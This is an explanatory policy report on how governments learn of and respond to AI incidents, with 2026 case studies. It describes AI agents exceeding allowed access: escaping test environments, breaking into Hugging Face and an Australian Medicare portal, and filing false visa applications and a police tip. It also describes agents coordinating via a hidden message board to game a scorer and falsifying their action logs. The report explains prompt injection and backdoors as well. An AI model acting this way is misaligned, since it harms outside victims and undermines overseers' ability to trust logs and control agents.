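# Government Responses to AI Incidents: Official Silence and the Design of Incident Reporting

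## What an AI incident is and how one reaches a government

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or breaches a limit that people have set for it. Examples include a chatbot persuading a user to make a dangerous medical decision and a program entering a computer without permission, even if it does no damage. Governments want to hear about incidents early because some call for a warning, an investigation or an order to switch something off. But governments rarely witness them. The company that built the system usually knows first, and for a while it may be the only party that knows. The underlying reason, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), is that a handful of companies hold the technical expertise in advanced AI and "the government is playing catch-up".

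Those companies are frontier developers, firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable AI models. Some laws identify them by the computing power they use and the revenue they earn. A developer makes a model in a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. During the run, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to what the developer wants. In the later stages, the model often practises whole tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training software rewards success.

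An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. It browses websites, runs code or sends messages, takes in the result and goes on to the next step. It is usually built from a model much like the one behind a chatbot, plus software that connects the model to its tools. A chatbot's bad answer does little until a human acts on it, but an agent can act on its own bad decisions.

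Developers also run safety evaluations, which test what a model can do (for example, whether it could help someone build a weapon) and whether it follows its instructions. They try to run these tests in an isolated computing environment with imitation websites and targets, but the isolation is sometimes imperfect. Because agents already act during training and evaluation, an incident can happen months before any customer uses the model, on machines that only the developer can inspect.

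### Control incidents, near misses and cybersecurity incidents

Specialists have not settled on one definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025 and adopted a broad working definition: any event that caused real-world harm or could have done so. US officials have since drawn finer lines. In October 2026 three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers: the standards institute NIST, the electronic intelligence agency NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA. The definitions used here come from the front of that document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's official name for all AI, so the title is less dramatic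 than it looks.)

The central term is "control incident", which means an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the limits of the task or maintain human oversight. These limits may be "explicit or implicit", so the operator need not have foreseen the exact misstep and forbidden it in writing. An incident can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company, as when an agent switches off its own monitoring on an internal machine.

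"Significant" is the vaguest word in the definition. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. The purchase was uninstructed but probably not significant. The agencies leave severity scores for future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime, so one developer could classify an event as an incident while another would not.

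A control incident can fall well short of what people usually mean by losing control of AI. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) reserve "loss of control" for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences could be catastrophic.

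A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while the agencies treat them as a separate category. One reason to collect reports of near misses is that they may greatly outnumber harmful incidents. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether the ratio is similar for AI. If it is, a government that hears only about harmful events will learn about only a small fraction of the ways controls fail.

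The agencies take the older idea of a cybersecurity incident from federal law and earlier NIST guidance. It is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers the confidentiality, integrity (freedom from tampering) or availability of information or an information system. The term also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of laws, security policies or acceptable use rules.

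A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a system or information. *AI Incident Management*, by two NIST staff members (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), drew a similar distinction in May 2026 in grammatical terms, with AI as either the subject or the object of the incident. One event can be both kinds of incident. If an agent breaks into another firm's server without being told to, the agent is the source of a control incident and the server is the target of a cybersecurity incident. But an agent that moves money without permission, or operates a robot arm it should have left alone, can cause a control incident without any hacking.

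### Why a hijacked agent counts as instructed

An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Suppose an attacker uses a prompt injection, hiding text on a web page that orders any agent reading it to forward its user's passwords. If an agent complies, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed because the agent followed the attacker's instruction, even though its operator never wanted this. They also treat an action as instructed if it results from a backdoor, a hidden trigger deliberately built into the model to set off behaviour of the attacker's choosing.

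The rule sorts events by cause. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a manipulated agent and an agent that crosses a boundary independently can produce similar headlines, though only the first case involves someone trying to make the system misbehave. The two also require different fixes. To counter hijacking, a company screens what its agents read and looks for the attacker, but when an agent strays on its own, the company has to examine the model, the training or the barriers around the test environment. A count of control incidents that included every hijacking would partly measure how active attackers had been.

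The drawback is that the classification depends on whether planted text set off the agent's behavior, which may take weeks to establish. Logs can show what the agent did long before then. While the question is open, a company that would rather report an attack than a misbehaving model has a motive to favor calling the incident an attack.

### Three invented cases

In a hypothetical case, a developer tells an agent to fill in a practice copy of a tax form. The practice page fails to load, so the agent finds the tax office's real website and files the form there. Nobody told it to do that, no attacker was involved, and the operator had clearly meant the task to stay in the practice environment. This is a control incident if a false filing counts as significant. It is doubtful that it is also a cybersecurity incident, because the agent used a public form much as anyone could, although a lawyer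 might argue that it broke the site's acceptable-use rules. Hoefer interprets a real 2026 episode, in which an Anthropic model filed visa applications, in much the same way.

Next, suppose an agent sorts a company's incoming mail. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and sends out the customer list. This is a cybersecurity incident targeting the list, and under the agencies' definition it is not a control incident. The classification would be less clear if the agent had gone beyond the attacker's instructions, for example by deleting logs the attacker never mentioned.

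In the last case, an agent under evaluation finds a badly configured gateway to the open internet and writes a command to go through it, but a monitor kills the process before the command runs. This seems to be a near miss unless the agent had to bypass an internal lock to reach the gateway. If it did, it had already compromised a control, and the control incident was complete before the monitor stepped in. Even without the lock, the event might count as a full incident under the cybersecurity definition, which covers imminent danger as well as actual damage.

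These answers depend on the wording. In its press release on the guidance, NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Under that description, the hijacked mail agent seems to count, but the agent at the gateway seems not to, however many internal restrictions it bypassed, because it affected nothing in the real world.

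### Dangers that are not incidents

All these definitions require that something went wrong or nearly did. Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can design a dangerous pathogen. The testers asked it to try, it broke no limits, and nobody was harmed, so this is neither a control incident nor a near miss. Wei and Heim would classify the discovery as an "issue", a condition that can lead to incidents once the system interacts with the outside world. Yet a president could reasonably care far more about this result than about a minor incident such as a stray tax form.

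Frontier AI developers also share information about dangerous capabilities outside formal incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of these developers, lists "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking, among the things its members share in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It distinguishes this ongoing sharing from incident reporting, which it describes as a formal notice, typically sent one way from company to authority after the event. The Forum also warns against rules that would accidentally make sharing trigger a duty to report. The concern is reasonable, since companies may stop sharing if every exchange has legal consequences, but it also serves the companies' interests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are parties to the sharing agreement, but the details of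 its implementation and use are unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system that would erase the boundary. Before releasing a model to the public, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about the model's safety. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. A test result showing a dangerous capability would count if the developer had claimed that the model lacked it. This system would cover dangers that the federal definitions miss. However, what counts as an incident would depend on how strong each developer's claims were, and a model kept for internal use might have no case at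 all.

### From event to action

Whatever the definition, news of an incident has to pass through several hands before a government does anything about it. In the simplest order:

1. Event: the AI system does something harmful or steps outside its limits.
2. Detection: somebody notices, and connects what happened with the AI system.
3. Developer's assessment: the company works out what occurred, how serious it is and whether anyone outside needs to know.
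4. Notification: the company or someone else tells an authority or an affected party.
5. Decision by the executive: the head of government, or an official acting for that person, decides what to do, which may be nothing.
6. Public statement: the government tells the public, or declines to.
7. Action: it orders a repair, opens an investigation, changes a rule.

Delays can occur at any stage between an incident and a government learning of it. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but the company didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay was in detection. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that this is a general weakness and that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

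Assessment can fail in subtler ways when incidents are poorly defined. In *All Governances Papers*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research defends the national-security definition with an analogy from cybersecurity. If a company defines an attack too narrowly, it misses attacks; if too widely, it overloads its staff; and if the definition is too complicated, staff are still debating the label while the damage spreads. Firms can also exploit vague rules. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers, facing unclear requirements about safety defects, denied that the faults under investigation were safety-related; one later recalled vehicles for the same faults.

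A company that has identified an incident may still hesitate to report it, because a candid account of what failed, and who knew it when, is also useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. In October 2026 the White House declared notification "not optional", but Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement left penalties and enforcement unclear. It can also be unclear who should report. If a hospital runs an agent on a model that another firm built, either might assume that the other will do it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

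The notice then goes to an official in an agency, and rarely to the president or prime minister. The official has to understand it and judge it worth passing up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, cautions governments not to assume that a reporting mandate substitutes for the capacity to respond, which seems plainly right. The last two links, acting and speaking publicly, can happen in either order, and one can happen without the other. A government can have a fault repaired without ever mentioning it, or condemn a company on television and do nothing more.

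### The channels by which word arrives

The developer is the best-informed source and has the most to lose. It can fail to detect an incident, assess it properly or notify the government. Because it controls all three steps, an outsider may be unable to tell which one failed.

Victims see the effects of an incident but often miss the cause, so they tend not to report it. A police force that receives a false tip, for example, has no particular reason to suspect an AI model. When an incident happens inside a developer's own systems, there is no outside victim to complain. Victims who do notice mostly tell a business. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product went to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time. A victim's report may therefore go back to the developer to assess.

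Outside evaluators, the specialist groups that test models at a developer's invitation, can find what the company's own staff overlooked. But they depend on the developer for access, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from notifying the government. Government testers can notify the government freely, but they examine only the models they receive, so they would miss an incident in the middle of a training run. Their findings can also stall inside their own agency before reaching the executive for a decision.

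An employee of the developer may know everything the company knows about an incident and disagree with its assessment, but still not notify the government. Fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason individuals do not file reports, according to Wei and Heim, and it persists even in anonymous systems.

Journalists generally learn of an incident because somebody in one of these positions has talked or published, so they miss incidents that everyone keeps quiet about. They may also lack the technical records to judge how serious an incident was. When they do publish, the public hears the news at the same time as the head of government, or earlier, and the executive has to decide what to say before its officials have established what happened.

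## How governments learned of the incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered other organisations' computers, or sent false information to public bodies, without being told to. In the main intrusions, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal, Anthropic's models got into three companies' systems, and Google's Gemini got into those of three more. The other main cases are 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a live State Department site and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Where the record is clear enough to tell, officials learned of the incident from the developer or the news rather than discovering it themselves.

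### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents got out of the isolated test environment and onto the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where AI developers store and share models, data and code. They downloaded four private code repositories while looking for material that would help them pass the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

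Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's monitoring tool did not alert it to odd activity on its internal network until 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, called Hugging Face, and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials. On 21 July OpenAI told the public that its test had caused the break-in, which people had known about for five days.

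Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions two other victims: a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service, which remains unnamed.

It is less clear when any government learned of the incidents. OpenAI's chronology of technical events does not mention notifying one, so it does not show whether US officials knew before the public did. State officials certainly lacked information afterwards. Otto (2026) reports in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the technical report came out.

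### Two months of warnings

The most useful part of OpenAI's report is about what happened before July. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it had no way to reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get to the internet through an internal server that supplies software packages, and failed, but left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent, missing a different file, left a note there asking any other agent to upload it. More agents came across the notes and added their own, and the server turned into a message board. By 26 May agents had used it to reach the internet. (The chronology at the back of the report puts the first stray file even earlier, on 20 April.)

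OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at least three times. Around 26 May, an internal team observed message-board activity and internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board and moving through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on 4 July, the server failed under the load of the agents' activity. After finding that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, responders took the server offline, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about and warned its maker of the flaw. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were accessing the internet again the next day.

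OpenAI says nobody intervened because the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". It adds that this kind of behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This explanation seems believable. Security staff who receive an alert about network traffic check whether an intruder has got in, and here the traffic came from the company's own test, which was apparently doing roughly what a hacking test does.

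OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the security staff received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, investigated both, and let the evaluations continue. The failure was in how they assessed the alerts, so the more relevant repairs in the company's plan are measures such as deciding in advance which behaviours staff must escalate and who has the authority to halt a run.

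The forbidden internet access in May appears to meet the definition of a control incident that three US agencies published in October, if one accepts that it was "significant". It happened about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An authority that received reports of such events could have asked questions while the problem was still mostly confined to OpenAI's own machines, though it might not have understood the answers any better than the on-call staff did.

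### What METR was allowed to see

OpenAI also let in outside investigators. Two staff from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

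It found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined the attack even though their reasoning showed they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

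In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions by making one command appear in place of another. All the examples were small, but they matter for incident reporting because a developer's logs are the main evidence behind any notice it sends to a government, and the agents under investigation had tampered with some of those logs.

OpenAI set most of the limits on the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official window as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts it reviewed came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier events in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its planned repairs.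 METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

METR can explain much about why agents attacked Hugging Face, but almost nothing about whether people at OpenAI should have stopped the agents in June or whom they should have told. On those questions, the public has mainly OpenAI's own account. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for the company and assisting its lawyers.

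METR could not settle some questions even within its window. Its data missed a small fraction of the agents' communications, and the transcripts were so long that it had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It does not know why so many of the attacking agents stopped early on 12 July.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says that no redaction was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It also says the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting anyone in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their substantive claims, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But investigators with a legal right of entry would not depend on being invited.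 A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched billions of its earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. By 12 August, its security team had documented one victim overseas.

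In June, an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding the right ones. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted by Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the model then gained non-public access to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

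It is disputed how much of a break-in this was. The news site The Record examined old versions of the portal and found that it had allowed guest access since 2025, so the agent may partly have done what any visitor was allowed to do. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), an unsigned blog post that collects other outlets' reporting. According to the post, The Record's analysis came before OpenAI's fuller statement and does not cover the commands and credentials.

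The notice is easier to follow, because ministers later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from them. OpenAI's security team sent an email at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, to an address where members of the public can report security weaknesses. Services Australia's cybersecurity team found it at 2.12 pm on 11 September during a daily check of the inbox, spent the following Monday checking whether the weakness was real, and confirmed it on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived, though one might have expected the institute to be among the first told.

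OpenAI had a better way to tell the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman did not mention the incident, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. Altman may not have known about it, but that would be a different kind of failure, since the security team had written it up in August.

The company waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a full account. In its statement of 29 September, it conceded that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary hearing. He said of the access, "That should not have happened," and added that the company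 should have handled its response better (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*).

Wanting to get the facts straight is a respectable reason for delay, because a government that receives a half-understood warning may waste effort on it or frighten people for nothing. But the account the agency received after four weeks was still incomplete. The September email, as quoted by Information Age, said the review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The public statement 19 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The investigation may have found more in between, or the email may have meant patients' credentials. Either way, the email didn't tell the agency that credentials had been taken, which any security team would want to know because stolen credentials need replacing quickly.

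The government's own nine-day delay also deserves some of the blame. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox meant for such reports, so staff tested the weakness and started repairs. Senior officials were slow to learn the more important news, that an American company's AI had got in without being instructed to. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian. By then, Information Age reports, government staff were worried that the company would announce the breach before Canberra was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it first, on 23 September US time, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure the next day.

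OpenAI's review had also found activity at three other Australian agencies. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the company, OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, after the story was already public. OpenAI said it delayed the last notice because the model's access to the institute looked like ordinary public access and fell below its threshold for disclosure. Gibson reports that separate attempts to get around the institute's access controls had failed. OpenAI did not explain the threshold beyond this one example. The company therefore decided, by a private rule, whether a public agency learned that AI agents had tried to get around its access controls.

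Outside researchers independently noticed some of this activity. Bot Mutiny reports that groups of agents probed the same Australian institute and two American sites in May and June, and that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, linked the agents to OpenAI. Smalley and Greig report that one target was the US Education Department's website, which the agents failed to breach.

### Anthropic's and Google's cases

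In July, Anthropic revealed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three entities. Smalley and Greig note that the company did not name them. The Straits Times adds only that the access happened during testing. Withholding the names can be a courtesy to the victims, but it also prevents others from asking them when they found out, and from whom. Anthropic may have told them within hours or within months. The disclosure doesn't show which, so it would be unfair to say that reporting failed, or where.

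Gemini's intrusions happened during a test run by an outside laboratory. According to The Straits Times, the model got into the systems by guessing login credentials. Responsibility for noticing an intrusion is split between the laboratory, which runs the test and sees the logs, and Google, which built the model, so a victim could reasonably expect to hear from either.

The visa applications and the police tip are stranger cases because the authorities had the evidence before Anthropic understood it. The State Department's site received the 20 applications and the Philadelphia police received the tip, but neither authority knew that a model had produced them. By Hoefer's dates, Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip, during which the police could have acted on false information. Once Anthropic knew, it notified the authorities fairly quickly. The White House's insistence on notification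 that October would not have helped much here, because Anthropic could not report incidents it had not yet found.

### The delays compared

The table lists the cases with enough dates to compare. The Medicare dates are in Australian time, except for the public announcement. In that case, the delay between the access and the email was just under 83 days. Press accounts often give 84 because they use universal time for the access and Australian time for the email.

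| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Victim or authority told | Public knew | Delays | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July; connected to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July, by direct contact; the victim already knew of the break-in | 16 July (break-in), 21 July (cause) | 8 days to find, 1 to tell | Assessment of earlier alerts |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, by email to a public inbox; read 11 September | 23 September, US time | Up to 54 days to find, at least 29 to tell, 9 more to reach the Prime Minister's office | Detection, then notification |
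| Victorian health department (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | 10 September | By 29 September | About 2 months to find, 4 weeks to tell | Detection, then notification |
| NSW crime statistics bureau (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | 18 September | By 29 September | About 2 months to find, 5 weeks to tell | Detection, then notification |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (OpenAI) | June | Mid-August | 24 September | By 29 September | About 2 months to find, 6 weeks to tell | Detection, then assessment |
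| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | October | About 2 months to find, roughly a week to tell | Detection |

Most of the public anger in Australia was about the 29 days OpenAI stayed silent after discovering the incident, understandably, since the company chose to wait. But the longer delay was the 54 days before that, when apparently nobody at the company knew. A rule requiring developers to report within a few days of discovery would have sharply shortened the silence but would not have led OpenAI to discover the incident sooner.

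In the Hugging Face case, how quickly OpenAI gave notice would depend on the definition of "discovery". OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents with the break-in, which is about as fast as anyone could ask. But its staff had first traced suspicious activity to those evaluations on 27 June and let them continue. Measured from that date, notice took more than three weeks, and the break-in happened during that time.

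## What counts as official silence

Official silence means that a national executive has given no public account of an AI incident or danger. The national executive is the head of government and the offices and agencies that answer to that person. Any claim of silence needs to specify the incident or danger and the time period, because a president who talks about AI every day can still be silent about one break-in, and a government that has said nothing may explain it a few days later.

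People also use the word for quite different kinds of behaviour. Suppose an AI agent gets into a water company's computers, although nobody told it to. Critics might accuse the government of silence in any of these situations:

1. Not knowing: the developer has told nobody, so the president has nothing to talk about.
2. Knowing and saying nothing: officials have briefed the president, and the public hears nothing, or hears "no comment".
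3. A minimal statement: a spokesperson says the government is "monitoring" the matter, which shows awareness but gives no facts, judgement or plan.
4. Denying the danger: the president says that AI agents of this kind threaten nobody.
5. Acting without explaining: the government makes the developer withdraw the model and keeps its reasons to itself.
6. Speaking without acting: the president condemns the developer on television, and no order, investigation or rule follows.

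Only one of the six cases, knowing about an incident and saying nothing, is silence in the everyday sense. All six are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. Faster reports from developers would help a government that does not know about incidents, but not one that has been fully briefed and keeps quiet.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of the six applies. A police agency that says "no comment" may know nothing about the incident, or may be investigating it in secret. The label "speaking without acting" is also provisional, because a government's recent demand may not have had time to lead to action.

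### June: an order and a letter

On 2 June 2026, before the summer's break-ins, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. The framework would let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. Around the same time, according to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House posted on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

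None of this was silence, because the order is public and sets deadlines, and the president announced in advance that part of it would be secret.

Ten days later, at 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it obtained a licence. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, but had received only "verbal evidence" of it.

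The public learned about the order from the company. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter.

This is the clearest case in the record of acting without explaining. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, identifies two legal grounds cited in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to require licences where goods might reach foreign military intelligence. It also finds no precedent for using those grounds to restrict every foreign person worldwide. From the legal grounds, a company can learn which powers the government is using, but not what the government found.

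(The jailbreak was not a control incident, incidentally, because no agent had acted uninstructed.)

The explanation came in pieces. On 26 June Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. The broadcaster DW lists conditions from a Lutnick letter seen by Reuters, including that Anthropic would proactively look for security risks and address them. These were reasons for ending the restriction, but the reasons for imposing it remained largely unexplained.

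In mid-July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, about the decision. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, and that other departments had not reviewed the decision because no such review was required. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm with the White House. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

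Congress got a partial account five weeks late, without the findings. Withholding some details was sensible, because details of a working jailbreak help people who want to use it. But Anthropic says the technique exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and without the government's evidence an outsider can't tell whether it was right.

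Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that even the June order continued the administration's reliance on executive discretion.

### July and August: "monitoring"

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later an unnamed White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had received a briefing on the incident and was monitoring it, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

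That statement is minimal, but it shows that the White House knew by 23 July at the latest. It doesn't say when Kratsios was briefed, so it's unclear whether the White House was keeping quiet in the days before OpenAI's announcement or didn't know who was behind the break-in. For the earliest days, ignorance seems much more likely, because OpenAI itself had not yet noticed, as House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) pointed out in a letter to its chief executive.

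*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported on the same day that the FBI had declined to comment. The FBI almost certainly knew about the break-in by then, so it appears to have known and said nothing. This is weak evidence of indifference, however, because a law enforcement agency might decline to comment whether or not it had opened an investigation.

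When a reporter asked about the rogue agent on 29 July, Trump said, "We're looking at controls. We're also making sure that we lead," as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Trump says he's looking at AI controls after OpenAI rogue agent* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026), in *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*, adds that Trump called AI "bigger than anything ever was". This goes a step beyond monitoring, since Trump mentioned something the government might do. It was still a minimal statement. He didn't specify which controls, on whom, or when, and he spoke eight days after OpenAI's announcement.

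*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August, and that the meeting produced the voluntary framework for testing models. The framework would probably have come without the Hugging Face incident, because the June order had given agencies 60 days to design it, and that period ended on 1 August.

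The administration then declined to publish the framework, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety noted. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* called the result a regulatory "black box". As with the June letter, the administration acted without explaining itself. But the letter restricted one company for under three weeks, whereas the framework is a standing procedure for any developer with a sufficiently capable model.

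Critics in both parties soon complained about the president. Reuters' *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026), published on 6 August, quotes the Democratic senator Ron Wyden, who said Trump had been "AWOL", and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, who wanted at least a rudimentary regulator. The White House did not answer Reuters' request for comment. Wyden's charge seems too strong, since the White House had gathered the whole industry that week to settle a testing procedure. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar was more accurate when he complained of a "voluntary" review that nobody had seen.

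The White House said little in August, but the American government as a whole was not silent. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that, on the day of the White House meeting, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the break-in, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. On 10 September, *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) revealed that the Republican senator Josh Hawley was leading a Senate investigation of the company.

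### September to December: from "hoax" to "not optional"

On 14 September President Trump wrote on social media that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax. He added that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) quotes both remarks.

In the quoted words, Trump dismissed predictions of takeover and extinction, but he did not deny that agents had broken into Hugging Face. Someone could consistently believe that the break-in was real and that the extinction talk was nonsense. Still, "all other things bad" is a sweeping phrase, and an official who read it would not have concluded that the president wanted to hear about more incidents.

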